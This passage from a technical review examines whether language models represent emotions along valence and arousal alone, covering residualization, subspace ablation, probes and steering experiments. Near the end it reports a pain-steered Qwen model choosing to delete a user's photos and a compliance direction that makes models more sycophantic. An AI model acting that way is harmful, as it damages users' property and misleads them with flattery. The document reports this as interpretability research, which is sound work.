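The arousal ratings also depend too heavily on two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, which account for 58% of the variance. They are the only emotions to which Llama gave negative arousal ratings (−0.60 and −0.47). Relief is at exactly zero, and most of the others are above 0.35. An axis that gave sadness and disappointment one value and the other 25 emotions another would correlate with the ratings at 0.79.

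So a direction that represents dejection could easily look like an arousal axis. Ratings of calm or sleepy would help distinguish the two, but the Reddit list has no such emotions.

The list also affects the circle that Sun and colleagues report. They projected the emotion vectors onto the fitted plane, fitted a circle to the points, and divided the mean distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This "circularity" was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

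A perfect circle would score infinity, but shapes that are not circles make a more useful comparison. Points spread evenly over a filled disc score 2.83 when measured from its centre, slightly more than Qwen3-14B. Llama's 27 pairs of ratings, which involve no activations, score about 3.8 when measured from their average. They leave a hole in the middle because none of Llama's valence ratings fall between −0.30 and 0.50.

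Sun and colleagues correctly point out that their method does not strictly guarantee a circle, since the ratings describe single words while the vectors come from whole comments. But they used regression to choose a plane that reproduces those ratings, and the correlations were 0.97 and 0.87. Apart from some stretching along either axis, most of the arrangement has to follow from the ratings, so the circle adds little evidence beyond the correlations.

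### From comments to single words

Sun and colleagues tested the axes on data that wasn't used to fit them. They ran 44,728 English words through Llama one at a time, projected the activations onto the two axes and compared the results with the human ratings in NRC-VAD. The valence axis correlated with rated valence at 0.71, and the arousal axis with rated arousal at 0.23. The valence axis therefore accounts for about half of the variance in valence ratings, and the arousal axis for about 5% of the variance in arousal ratings. Both correlations are highly significant, as even a correlation of 0.02 would be with this many words.

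The paper argues that the arousal axis loses accuracy on single words because arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't convey. This is probably partly right, and the paper cites earlier work that found the same difficulty. But the people who rated the words for NRC-VAD also saw them without a situation, and the valence axis lost much less accuracy going from comments to single words.

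Sun and colleagues report only one correlation between the arousal axis and ratings that played no part in fitting it, and at 0.23 it is much lower than 0.87. This low figure does not show that the axis would fail on new comments, which resemble the text it came from more closely. The axis is also not pure noise, since steering along it made generated text more or less activated.

### Arousal on PC2, if the list is long enough

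In base Gemma 27B, PC2 correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67 without any fitting. Hollowell shuffled the ratings 5,000 times and never obtained a correlation that high. So at least one model has an arousal axis that doesn't depend on regression. This seems to contradict the result for Llama.

Hollowell traced the disagreement to the number of emotions. When he recomputed the components from random sets of 27 of his 171 emotions, arousal no longer matched PC2 in two sets out of three. The median correlation fell to 0.43, with the middle half of the sets between 0.19 and 0.65. He also ruled out two other explanations. The correlation was 0.62 without the cleaning step that removes neutral variation, and 0.64 with NRC-VAD ratings for 161 of the emotions. When he fitted several components to the ratings, as Sun and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.89.

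A short list of emotions alone can therefore hide the axis, but this may not fully explain the Llama result. A quarter of the random sets still gave correlations above 0.65, and random draws from 171 emotions will usually include some calm ones. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Hollowell measured only PC2 while Sun and colleagues looked for the best single component.

The list of emotions can matter this much because PC2 and PC3 explain nearly the same amount of variance in Gemma. The vectors are therefore spread about equally in every direction within the plane of those two components, which gives principal component analysis little basis for choosing one pair of perpendicular axes over another. Adding or dropping a few emotions can rotate both axes, so PC2 may stop lining up with arousal even if the arousal direction stays the same.

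The same thing happens between layers. A component's sign is arbitrary, so Hollowell used one sign convention for every layer. PC2's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stayed positive from layer 27 onward and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38. Before layer 27, PC1 or PC3 matched arousal best.

Yet the emotions moved little. By layer 26, the cosine similarities between them matched those at layer 31 at about 0.98. At layer 26, PC2 alone correlated with arousal at only 0.41, ignoring sign, while the best combination of PC2 and PC3 correlated at 0.71. At layer 31, the best combination correlated at 0.75. Overfitting is a minor concern because fitting two components to 45 random ratings would give a correlation of only about 0.21. In Gemma, then, arousal lies in the plane of PC2 and PC3, but arousal ratings are needed to find its direction within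 that plane.

### Arousal depends on who wrote the stories

Hollowell used one set of stories throughout. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stories matter. Two small models, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, whose training data and code are public, each wrote a set of stories about the same 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets.

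The correlation between PC1 and valence peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and story set. The correlation between PC2 and arousal peaked at 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's stories, and at 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's. (The layer-by-layer values give slightly different peaks, 0.21 and 0.20 on Apertus's stories and 0.45 and 0.43 on Gemma's.) Both models had higher arousal correlations on Gemma's stories, so the difference can't come from each model doing best on its own writing.

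van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, but they did not test this. Another possible factor is noise, because they had nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the studies of Claude and Gemma 2. Nine stories can't cover 100 topics, so differences in topic won't cancel out. Noise of this kind does most damage to components with small variances, which would leave valence relatively safe and make arousal easy to lose.

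Valence was not entirely stable either. When Gemma-4-E4B read its own stories, PC1's correlation with valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two arrangements of vectors are, ignoring rotation, and equals 1 when they are identical. Every pair of layers in this model scored at least 0.73, so valence had probably moved off PC1 without disappearing, much as arousal moves off PC2 in Gemma 2.

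Evidence from images supports the same conclusion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that accept both text and images. They used seven sources, which gave 21 sets of vectors: stories by three models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. PC1 generally agreed with human valence ratings more closely than PC2 did with arousal ratings, and the arousal agreement varied more across sources.

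With only six emotions, a high correlation in any single set is weak evidence. Random ratings would correlate with a component at above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 6% of the time. Sadness is also the only one of the six that is plausibly low in arousal, so an arousal axis would again be hard to distinguish from a sadness axis.

Xing and colleagues found that the source affected the arrangement of the six emotions more than the model did. Using the same alignment measure, the median similarity was 0.99 between different models given the same source, and 0.90 between different sources given to the same model. Some sources of each kind, text and images, matched arousal well and others poorly, so the difference between text and images doesn't fully explain the result. If the source determines whether PC2 looks like arousal, a plot made from a single set of stories partly reflects the choice of stories.

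PC2 may also represent something other than arousal. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B by the firm Dejan, describes a second component that, judging by the words at its two ends, separates hostile emotions from tranquil ones and does not correspond neatly to arousal.

### Why stop at two?

Models may still represent arousal even if the second axis is unstable. The results from Gemma 2 suggest that arousal can be read from the vectors fairly well, given enough emotions and some human ratings. But the two-dimensional account needs arousal to stand out from other dimensions. Valence arguably does, because it usually explains the most variance and appears without any fitting. Arousal and at least one other dimension explain nearly the same amount of variance, and which of them comes second depends on the choice of words, layer and stories.

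Being able to fit an arousal axis by regression is not a reason to rank arousal second, after valence. Sun and colleagues' procedure would also return an axis for dominance or hostility, and with enough components it would fit those ratings well too. A fair comparison would fit an axis for each of several scales, using the same k and λ, and test how well each axis predicted the ratings of emotions left out of the fit. If the predictions were clearly best for arousal, that would be a reason to rank it second, but not yet a reason to ignore the other scales.

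A fitted arousal axis also weakens the variance claim. The variance along such an axis is a weighted average of the variances of the components it combines. If the valence axis is close to PC1, an arousal axis at right angles to it can explain little more variance than PC2, and it explains less the more it draws on smaller components. In Gemma the loss is small, since an equal mixture of PC2 and PC3 explains 12.5% of the variance, compared with 13.4% for PC2. In Llama, where arousal is spread more widely across components, the loss could be larger.

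Uncertainty about the axis also makes it harder to remove arousal and study what remains. Llama's two arousal axes had a cosine similarity of about 0.65 at the layer where they agreed least, so removing one there would leave 58% of the squared length of the other. Some of what then looked like a third dimension of emotion could be arousal that the removed axis had missed.

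## What is left of an emotion direction once valence is regressed out?

Most of the variance is left, and it is probably enough to tell many emotions apart, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would subtract valence from a set of emotion vectors, confirm on new text that valence is gone, and then try to identify emotions from what remains. Hollowell's retrieval test, which matched emotions between Gemma models after deleting the first two components, comes closest. But those components are only roughly valence and arousal, and he matched average vectors, not single texts. He leaves to future work which emotions the remaining components distinguish.

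PC1 accounts for more variance than any other direction, so removing any single direction from Claude's vectors leaves at least 73% of the variance. Regressing out valence ratings would leave somewhat more, roughly 78 to 83% if the 45 rated emotions are typical, because the ratings match PC1 imperfectly. It is not yet known whether the remaining variance identifies the emotion.

### Projection and regression

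Residualization can mean two different procedures. Projection needs a valence direction **w** of length 1, and subtracts from each emotion vector however much of it points along **w**:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

To remove arousal as well, one subtracts a second term:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_1)\,\mathbf{w}_1 - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_2)\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

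Subtracting two directions one after the other removes both only if they are orthogonal. Otherwise the second subtraction puts back some of what the first removed, and the result depends on the order. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that the order does not matter when the directions are orthogonal, which is a good reason to apply Gram–Schmidt before subtracting either one.

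Regression needs ratings instead of a direction. Let y_e be the valence rating of emotion e. For each coordinate j of the vectors, one fits a straight line across the emotions and keeps the errors r:

$$v_{e,j} = a_j + b_j\,y_e + r_{e,j}, \qquad b_j = \frac{\sum_e (y_e-\bar y)\,v_{e,j}}{\sum_e (y_e-\bar y)^2}$$

To regress out both valence and arousal, we add a term c_j z_e, where z_e is the arousal rating, and fit both slopes at once. The same method works on a single probe score, such as one for how "angry" a text looks.

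Projection sets every vector's component along **w** to zero, but other directions may still correlate with the valence ratings. Regression removes the correlation with the ratings from every coordinate, but the vectors may still differ along **w** wherever an emotion's position differs from the one its rating predicts. If **w** is the list of regression slopes b_j scaled to length 1, projection also removes all correlation with the ratings, because the covariance between the ratings and the coordinates points along **w**.

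### The five emotions without valence

In the invented example, the ratings equal the model's own coordinates, so both procedures give the same result.

| Emotion | Without valence (arousal, control) | Without valence or arousal (control) |
|---|---|---|
| joyful | (1, 0) | 0 |
| serene | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| angry | (1, 1) | 1 |
| afraid | (1, −1) | −1 |
| sad | (−2, 0) | 0 |

Removing valence eliminates 75% of the variance, but all five points stay distinct, so a classifier could still identify every emotion. This isn't evidence against the two-dimensional account, because much of the remaining separation comes from arousal, which alone distinguishes joyful, serene and sad. When arousal is also removed, those three coincide, and only the remaining gap between angry and afraid counts against the decoding claim.

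Removing valence also changes which emotions look alike. Joyful and angry have a cosine similarity of −0.65 in the full example, but 0.71 without valence, because both are high in arousal. A plot of residual vectors can therefore show groupings that look new but only reflect arousal.

Regressing out people's valence ratings can even create a distinction between emotions that have the same valence in the model. Suppose that people rate angry at −1, afraid at −2 and sad at −3, while all three are at −2 on the model's valence axis. The ratings still correlate with the model's valence at 0.97, but the fitted slope is 0.94, so regression subtracts different amounts from angry and afraid and leaves them 0.94 apart on that axis. A classifier trained on the residuals could use that gap.

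If the valence value regressed out of each text is the rating of its emotion label, the amount subtracted depends on the label the classifier is supposed to predict. Projection avoids this problem by applying the same transformation to every text. Regression can avoid it too if the valence value is estimated from the text itself, for instance by a separately trained valence probe.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took Llama-2-7B's activations on thousands of place names and subtracted everything that a place's country predicts. A probe could then recover almost none of the overall variation in latitude and longitude, but it still ordered places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The subtraction could not have created this order, because it removed the same amount from every place in a country. An emotion researcher could similarly group emotions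 into narrow bands of valence, subtract each band's average, and test only distinctions within bands.

### Valence that stays behind

Human ratings are an imperfect proxy for whatever valence a model represents. In Claude, PC1 correlates with the ratings at 0.81, so regressing the ratings out leaves 1 − 0.81², or 34%, of that component's variance. Hollowell measured a correlation of 0.72 in base Gemma 27B, which leaves 48%. This leftover PC1 variance in Gemma is about 13% of the total variance, nearly as much as all of PC2. A classifier that identified emotions from the residuals might be using only this leftover part of PC1.

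Regression alone can't show whether the leftover is something other than valence or valence that the ratings miss. Raters judged single words, while the vectors come from whole stories, so some mismatch is likely even if PC1 is pure valence.

Regressing out several measures of valence instead of one helps a little. Xing and colleagues compared PC1 with both the 1977 ratings and NRC-VAD, and found median correlations of 0.90 and 0.93 across their 21 sets of six emotion vectors. Correlations with the 1977 ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, so regressing those ratings out would leave between 4% and 78% of PC1's variance, depending on the set. The two sets of ratings will also share some errors, because both groups of raters saw words without context. A valence measure taken from the stories themselves, such as readers' ratings of each passage, would add more than another word list.

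Projection removes its chosen direction completely, but it can leave valence information behind because a model may carry valence along many directions. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a clear example in Qwen3-4B, using a classifier trained to separate positive from negative movie-review sentences. The classifier was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.909 with the full activations and 0.907 when it was retrained after a valence axis built from emotional stories was projected out. Removing random directions caused a smaller drop, so the axis did carry sentiment information, but almost all the information about sentiment remained after it was removed.

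In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They took the difference between the two group averages as a valence direction and compared it with a sentiment direction, the average activation on positive tweets and movie reviews minus the average on negative ones. The cosine similarity was only 0.04 to 0.23, but it rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 after they removed variation found in neutral text from the emotion vectors.

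Squaring these figures shows that projecting out the raw valence direction would remove at most 5% of the sentiment direction, while projecting out the cleaned one would remove 30 to 51%. Even all eight emotion vectors together covered only 41 to 67% of the sentiment direction. Sentiment and emotional valence differ somewhat, since a review can praise a sad film, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference. But finding that emotions were still identifiable after projecting out the raw direction would show very little, because nearly all of the sentiment direction would remain.

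Ablating valence while a model runs supports the same conclusion. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) projected a valence axis out of three models' activations. One model still classified sentiment correctly 82% of the time and another 69%, but the third fell to chance.

Removing valence thoroughly would therefore mean repeating the projection, training a new valence probe on the remainder each time, until no probe can predict valence on new text. This test matters more than the number of directions removed.

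Straight-line fits also miss curved relations. Suppose one coordinate measures emotional intensity, defined as the distance of valence from neutral. For emotions with valence ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, it equals 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Its correlation with valence is zero, so regressing out valence leaves it unchanged, even though valence determines it completely. The V-shaped maps that Choi and Weber found suggest that this is a realistic concern. In this example, adding squared valence to the regression would remove 92% of the coordinate's variance, and adding the absolute value of valence would remove all of it.

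### What removal takes with it

Removing valence too thoroughly also removes other emotional content. For example, if valence and control have a correlation of 0.5, regressing out valence removes a quarter of the variance in control. The procedure assigns all of that shared variance to valence, although the data don't determine whether it belongs to valence or to control. Projecting out PC1 may likewise remove part of the difference between fear and anger.

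*AI Mood Ring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a procedure for making emotion vectors that start out close together perpendicular to one another. This may be harmless for a short list of very different emotions. But in Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so the part of "afraid" perpendicular to "scared" keeps only 2.6% of its squared length. Hollowell's separate estimates of one emotion's vector typically differ by more than that. What remained of "afraid" would therefore be mostly noise, and failing to detect fear with it would not be evidence about whether the model represents fear.

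The same problem arises in image generators. *RASteer* (2026), which is about removing one concept from a diffusion model while sparing related ones, warns that fully subtracting what the concepts share can also weaken the target. Its method subtracts only a fraction of the shared part, and a smaller fraction when the overlap is large. For emotion vectors, a researcher could subtract 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the valence component and plot how accurately a classifier identifies valence and the emotion at each step. If emotion accuracy held up while valence accuracy fell to chance, over-removal would not be a concern.

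Circularity is harder to notice. Radwan's axis is the first principal component of nine emotion averages, and Sun and colleagues fitted theirs to the 27 vectors it describes. Removing either axis from the vectors that produced it gives misleading results, because a check on those vectors can't fail. Taking out the first principal component always removes the most variance that any single direction can, whether or not it represents valence. Projecting out the regression slopes always leaves exactly zero correlation with the ratings used in the fit, even if those ratings were shuffled first.

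The valence axis is best estimated from texts and emotions other than those being tested. To test whether angry and afraid still differ once valence is removed, for example, one would leave both out when estimating the axis. Otherwise a small difference in their valence ratings would tilt the axis towards whatever separates them, and projecting it out would remove part of the difference being tested. Repeating the test with axes from several sources would also be sensible, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence axis they recovered depended on which model had written the stories.

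Regressing even random ratings out of n emotion vectors removes 1/(n − 1) of their variance on average. This is 0.6% for 171 emotions, 4% for 27 and 20% for six. With six emotions, regressing out valence, arousal and squared valence together would remove an average of 60% of the variance even if all three were random numbers. A study of that size could easily mistake this loss for evidence that little emotion information remains without valence. Studies should therefore repeat the regression many times with shuffled ratings, and test whether removing real valence ratings reduces identification accuracy more than removing shuffled ones does.

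### Matched controls and the pain axis

Instead of regressing valence out, a researcher can choose texts that are already matched in valence and arousal. If a classifier separates angry passages from frightened ones that readers rate as equally unpleasant and equally high in arousal, neither scale explains its success. The passages themselves have to be rated, because emotion labels are a poor guide to whether they match. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), fear was meant to be the high-arousal state and sadness the lower-arousal one. But the sadness material was rated slightly higher in arousal than the fear material (3.75 against 3.41) and slightly more unpleasant (−2.16 against −1.82), so the two sets were much closer to a matched pair than to the planned contrast.

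The most extensive use of such controls is in a study of pain, which is not usually listed as an emotion but is unpleasant in much the same way as several emotions. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested whether language models represent pain as distinct from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. They studied 25 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

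The core set has 200 short sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain, defined broadly enough to include grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mostly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. One version follows a rigid template and another uses freer language, and every sentence ends with "I feel:". Further sets cover sadness, intense positive experiences, everyday facts, and injuries that cause no pain.

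The pain direction is the average activation on the pain sentences minus the average on all five controls. Tagliabue and colleagues then projected out the main directions of variation among the control sentences. Since the controls include both unpleasant and neutral sentences, this probably removed a good deal of valence, though they did not check it against ratings. Taking these directions from sentences without pain avoids the circularity described above.

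The direction separated pain from the controls on held-out sentences, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 for the freer sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 for the templated ones. It also separated pain from the intense positive experiences in every model. Painless injuries scored below pain but above the other controls, so the direction partly tracks injury.

### How the baseline sets the cosine

For the freer sentences, the pain direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear, 0.21 with negative emotion and 0.38 with sadness. Fear and negative emotion had a similarity of 0.68 with each other, so pain seems at first to be nearly orthogonal to a cluster of unpleasant states.

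Tagliabue and colleagues point out that this depends on how they built the directions. They subtracted the pooled controls, including fear and negative emotion, from pain, but only neutral sentences from fear and negative emotion. The table gives the cosines with other baselines, which they could compute for 23 of the models. The last column compares the pain directions from the two versions of the sentences.

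| Baseline | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | Two pain directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral for the rest | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Neutral for all | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

A small example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose each state has three coordinates, one for general unpleasantness, one for something specific to pain, and one for something specific to fear. Neutral is (0, 0, 0), pain is (1, 1, 0), and fear is (1, 0, 1). Measured from neutral, pain and fear have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting the average of fear and neutral from pain instead gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), which is perpendicular to fear. The similarity falls to zero because the baseline now includes fear, even though the states are the same and pain is still as unpleasant as fear.

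The figures measured from neutral are the most useful ones here, because they allow a rough residualization. If a, b and c are the cosines between pain and fear, pain and negative emotion, and fear and negative emotion, then projecting both control directions out of pain leaves this share of its squared length:

$$1 - \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2abc}{1 - c^2}$$

With a = 0.58, b = 0.77 and c = 0.66, about 40% of the pain direction is not shared with fear, anger and disgust.

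Near-orthogonality between the pain and fear directions wouldn't show that pain differs from fear in more than valence and arousal, even without the baseline problem. Any two directions lie in some plane, whatever the angle between them. On Russell's circle, for example, excitement and distress are perpendicular, yet pleasure and arousal describe both fully.

Three directions need not lie in one plane, so the cosines measured from neutral allow a better test. They correspond to angles of about 55° between pain and fear, 40° between pain and negative emotion, and 49° between fear and negative emotion. If all three directions lay in one plane, the largest angle would equal the sum of the other two, but 55° is far short of 89°. This suggests that unpleasant states alone span at least three dimensions. The result is tentative because averaging cosines over models can distort the angles, and each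 control direction comes from just 20 sentences. Noise and incidental subject matter both push directions out of a plane. The calculation is worth repeating in each model, with confidence intervals and many more sentences.

Tagliabue and colleagues report no valence or arousal ratings for their sentences, so their pain sentences may describe more unpleasant experiences than their fear sentences do. Their arousal set contains only positive experiences, which also differ from pain in valence. Separating pain from that set therefore doesn't rule out that arousal helps distinguish pain from sadness or from the milder controls.

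*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives another reason to distrust individual cosine similarities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. If cosine similarity measured shared unpleasantness, pain would be closer to anger than to joy. Pain and joy may share intensity, or subtracting anger as a control may have made the pain direction less similar to anger.

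Barenholtz reran the geometric tests without a language model, using fixed word vectors averaged over each sentence. The cosines changed with the baseline in the same way, including the small residual overlap with fear and negative emotion, so vocabulary alone can produce them. But Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain directions from their two sets of sentences had a similarity of only 0.14 to 0.30 in word vectors, compared with 0.61 in the language models. The agreement between differently worded sentences in the language models is better evidence for a distinct pain direction than the angle between pain and fear.

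### Steering with what remains

A residual direction may affect behaviour even if its geometry is hard to interpret. Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted much of the general unpleasantness from a pain direction and added the result to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B. They then made the model choose between deleting a user's photos and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photos 83% of the time, compared with 10% under a sadness vector of the same length, 7% under a fear vector and never without steering. If these choices depended only on how much unpleasantness the vector added, the sadness and fear vectors should have had at least as strong an effect.

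This is fairly good evidence that some effects of unpleasant directions go beyond valence, but weaker evidence that pain explains them. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse, so the vector may disrupt the choice instead of creating a motive. Most of the effect also disappeared at half the steering strength.

*The Geometry of Yes*, another LessWrong post, studies sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. It comes closer to the residual test for emotions, and its result favours the two-dimensional account. A "compliance" direction, averaged from vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, overlapped with positive emotion at 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. Steering along it raised the rate of sycophantic answers from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma.

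The experiment then projected a positive-emotion direction, the average of happy, loving and proud, out of the compliance direction. Steering with the remainder no longer raised sycophancy. The post calls this a reversal, but in Qwen the rate fell only to about 18%, barely below the starting point. Steering with positive emotion after projecting out compliance still made both models more sycophantic. The part that compliance shares with positive emotion therefore seems to produce the increase in sycophancy.

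That part may be valence, but happy, loving and proud are also all fairly high in arousal, and a loving or happy tone is usually warm. Repeating the projection with a valence axis that includes calm and serene emotions would help show whether sycophancy follows pleasantness in general or only this warmer kind.

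## What happens when the two-dimensional subspace is removed, or used alone?

No published study appears to have removed valence and arousal from a model's activations and then tried to identify emotions from what remained. Researchers have removed emotion directions, or a valence axis, and measured sentiment, but sentiment is mostly valence, so these experiments provide little evidence about a third dimension. Steering experiments are more informative because they show that changing valence and arousal alone can shift a model's tone, refusals and choices, but that some emotions that seem similar in both have opposite effects on behaviour.

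### Projecting out a plane

Subspace ablation applies the projection from the previous section to the activations on each text, instead of to the emotion vectors:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

The columns of **Q** are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, here a valence axis and an arousal axis. With two columns, this is the same two-term subtraction as before, written in a form that works for a subspace of any size.

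Two older methods remove a chosen property rather than a fixed set of directions. Iterative nullspace projection (2020) repeats the projection and retraining described in the previous section, each time removing the direction that the new linear classifier uses. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) works in one step, making the smallest average change to the activations that stops every linear classifier from beating a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the property after either method.

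### Old probes, new probes and the model's own output

Researchers can measure what an ablation removed by applying a probe trained before the ablation, training a new probe on the altered activations, or letting the model keep running and measuring its output.

Removing a subspace can affect an existing probe, a newly trained probe and the model's output differently. Suppose a model stores valence on two coordinates, and a probe uses only the first. Removing the first coordinate reduces the old probe to chance accuracy, but a new probe trained on the second can be just as accurate as the old one was. The model's output may not change either, if the model was using the second coordinate. So the old probe's accuracy shows whether that probe depended on the subspace, the new probe's accuracy shows whether the information is still available, and the output shows whether the model needed the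 subspace for the task.

This probably explains why the two ablations of a valence axis in the previous section gave different results. Radwan projected the axis out at every layer and token and used an old probe. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* used a new probe, whose AUC barely changed.

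The comparison isn't exact, because the models and measures differ, and removing an axis at every layer also changes what later layers compute. Part of the large drop could also come from the probe's threshold. Projection sets every text to zero on the valence axis. If the texts were not centred on zero before, this shifts all their scores the same way, and the old probe may label nearly every sentence positive. Its accuracy would then be close to 50%, as Radwan found in Qwen3-8B, even if other directions still ranked the sentences correctly. AUC would not show this drop, because it does not depend on a threshold.

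The new-probe result is the relevant one for the decoding claim, which concerns the information that the activations still hold.

### Random subspaces of the right size

Removing any part of the activations may do some damage, so researchers compare removing the two-dimensional subspace with removing a random one, which should have the same rank (number of dimensions). Equal rank is not enough, because a random subspace of rank r in a model with d dimensions contains on average only r/d of an activation's squared length, or 0.05% for a plane in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a plane fitted to emotional text will usually contain far more than that. Removing almost any plane fitted to data could therefore do more damage than removing a random one, whatever the fitted plane represents.

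Khan and colleagues measured this difference in two small Qwen2.5 models. Removing the seven-dimensional space of their emotion vectors changed 4.66% of the activations' squared length in the 0.5B model and 8.10% in the 3B model. Removing random spaces of the same rank changed 0.77% and 0.35%, so the change from the emotion ablation was about 6 times as large in the 0.5B model and 23 times as large in the 3B model.

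To correct for this, they subtracted only a fraction β of the emotion component, choosing β for each text so that the change was as large as in the random ablation:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \beta\,\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

The squared size of the change is proportional to β², so the averages above imply a β of roughly √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) = 0.21 in the larger one. Most of the emotion component therefore stayed in place. The matched test shows whether emotion directions matter more than random ones for a change of the same size, but finding out what happens when emotion information is gone requires full removal.

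A more demanding control would remove other directions along which the activations vary a lot, such as the main components of activations on neutral text. Khan and colleagues list such controls as future work. Another natural control for the valence-arousal plane is a plane through two other components of the same emotion vectors.

### The missing experiment

The decisive experiment would remove valence and arousal from the model's representations until new probes could no longer predict either one on new text, then train an emotion classifier on what remains and test it on unseen passages. The most important test is whether the classifier can distinguish emotions with similar valence and arousal, such as anger and fear, when the axes were fitted on other emotions. Sun and colleagues had the axes and labelled comments to attempt this, but their main experiments add vectors in the valence-arousal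 plane and never project the plane out.

The invented five-emotion model shows why overall accuracy is not enough. The last two rows of the table describe variants of that model in which control does not exist.

| What the classifier can use | Accuracy on all five | Angry against afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal and control | 100% | 100% |
| Valence and arousal only | 80% | 50% |
| Control only (plane removed) | 60% | 100% |
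| Plane removed, no control | 20% | 50% |
| Plane removed, no control, but a second copy of valence and arousal elsewhere | 80% | 50% |

With the plane removed, the classifier can still identify angry and afraid from control, but it has to guess among joyful, serene and sad. Its accuracy is therefore (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓)/5 = 60%, compared with a chance level of 20%. Above-chance accuracy after this ablation is not good evidence for a third dimension, because the model in the last row, which represents only valence and arousal, scores 80% after the same ablation. Only the matched pair distinguishes the two models.

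The reverse experiment, which keeps only the plane, would test the decoding claim even more directly. It would also be even easier to run, and no study seems to report it either. The closest result is Hollowell's retrieval test with only two components kept, but that test used average vectors instead of single texts, and principal components instead of fitted axes.

### Removing emotions and measuring sentiment

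Khan and colleagues removed the directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and then prompted each model to classify a text as positive or negative. They compared the model's output probabilities for the two answers.

Full removal lowered accuracy on tweets from about 87% to 78% in both models, while removing random subspaces of the same rank lowered it by less than a point. In the size-matched test on 600 tweets, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, by 2.39 points in the 0.5B model (about 14 extra mistakes) and 1.10 points in the 3B model (about 7). On movie reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, or about 4 and 3 extra mistakes.

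They ran eight such comparisons, counting versions with and without the removal of neutral variation. After they adjusted for the number of tests, all four results on tweets remained significant, but none of the four on movie reviews did. The tweet results for the 3B model are fragile, though, because a stricter method gave confidence intervals that included zero.

The models still classified 78% of tweets correctly after Khan and colleagues removed all eight emotion directions, well above the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that these directions cover only part of the sentiment direction. Another is that they changed a single layer and only the tokens of the text itself, so the tokens that follow the text could already have picked up its sentiment in earlier layers.

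This is modest evidence that the models use emotion directions when they judge sentiment, at least for tweets, but it has almost no bearing on whether two dimensions are enough. A model that represented only valence would also do worse after the ablation, and losing the difference between anger and fear would not change a model's positive-or-negative judgements. Asking the same models to name the emotion in a tweet, with only the valence-arousal plane removed, would come much closer to the missing experiment.

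### Steering along two axes

Sun and colleagues tested the causal claim by steering Llama in twelve directions around their plane while it continued stories and answered factual questions. Automatic scorers rated the results on scales from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering toward the two ends of the valence axis changed rated valence by +0.75 and −0.73, and steering toward the two ends of the arousal axis changed rated arousal by +0.50 and −0.16.

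Steering towards positive valence also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people's ratings of language, which follow the V shape described earlier.

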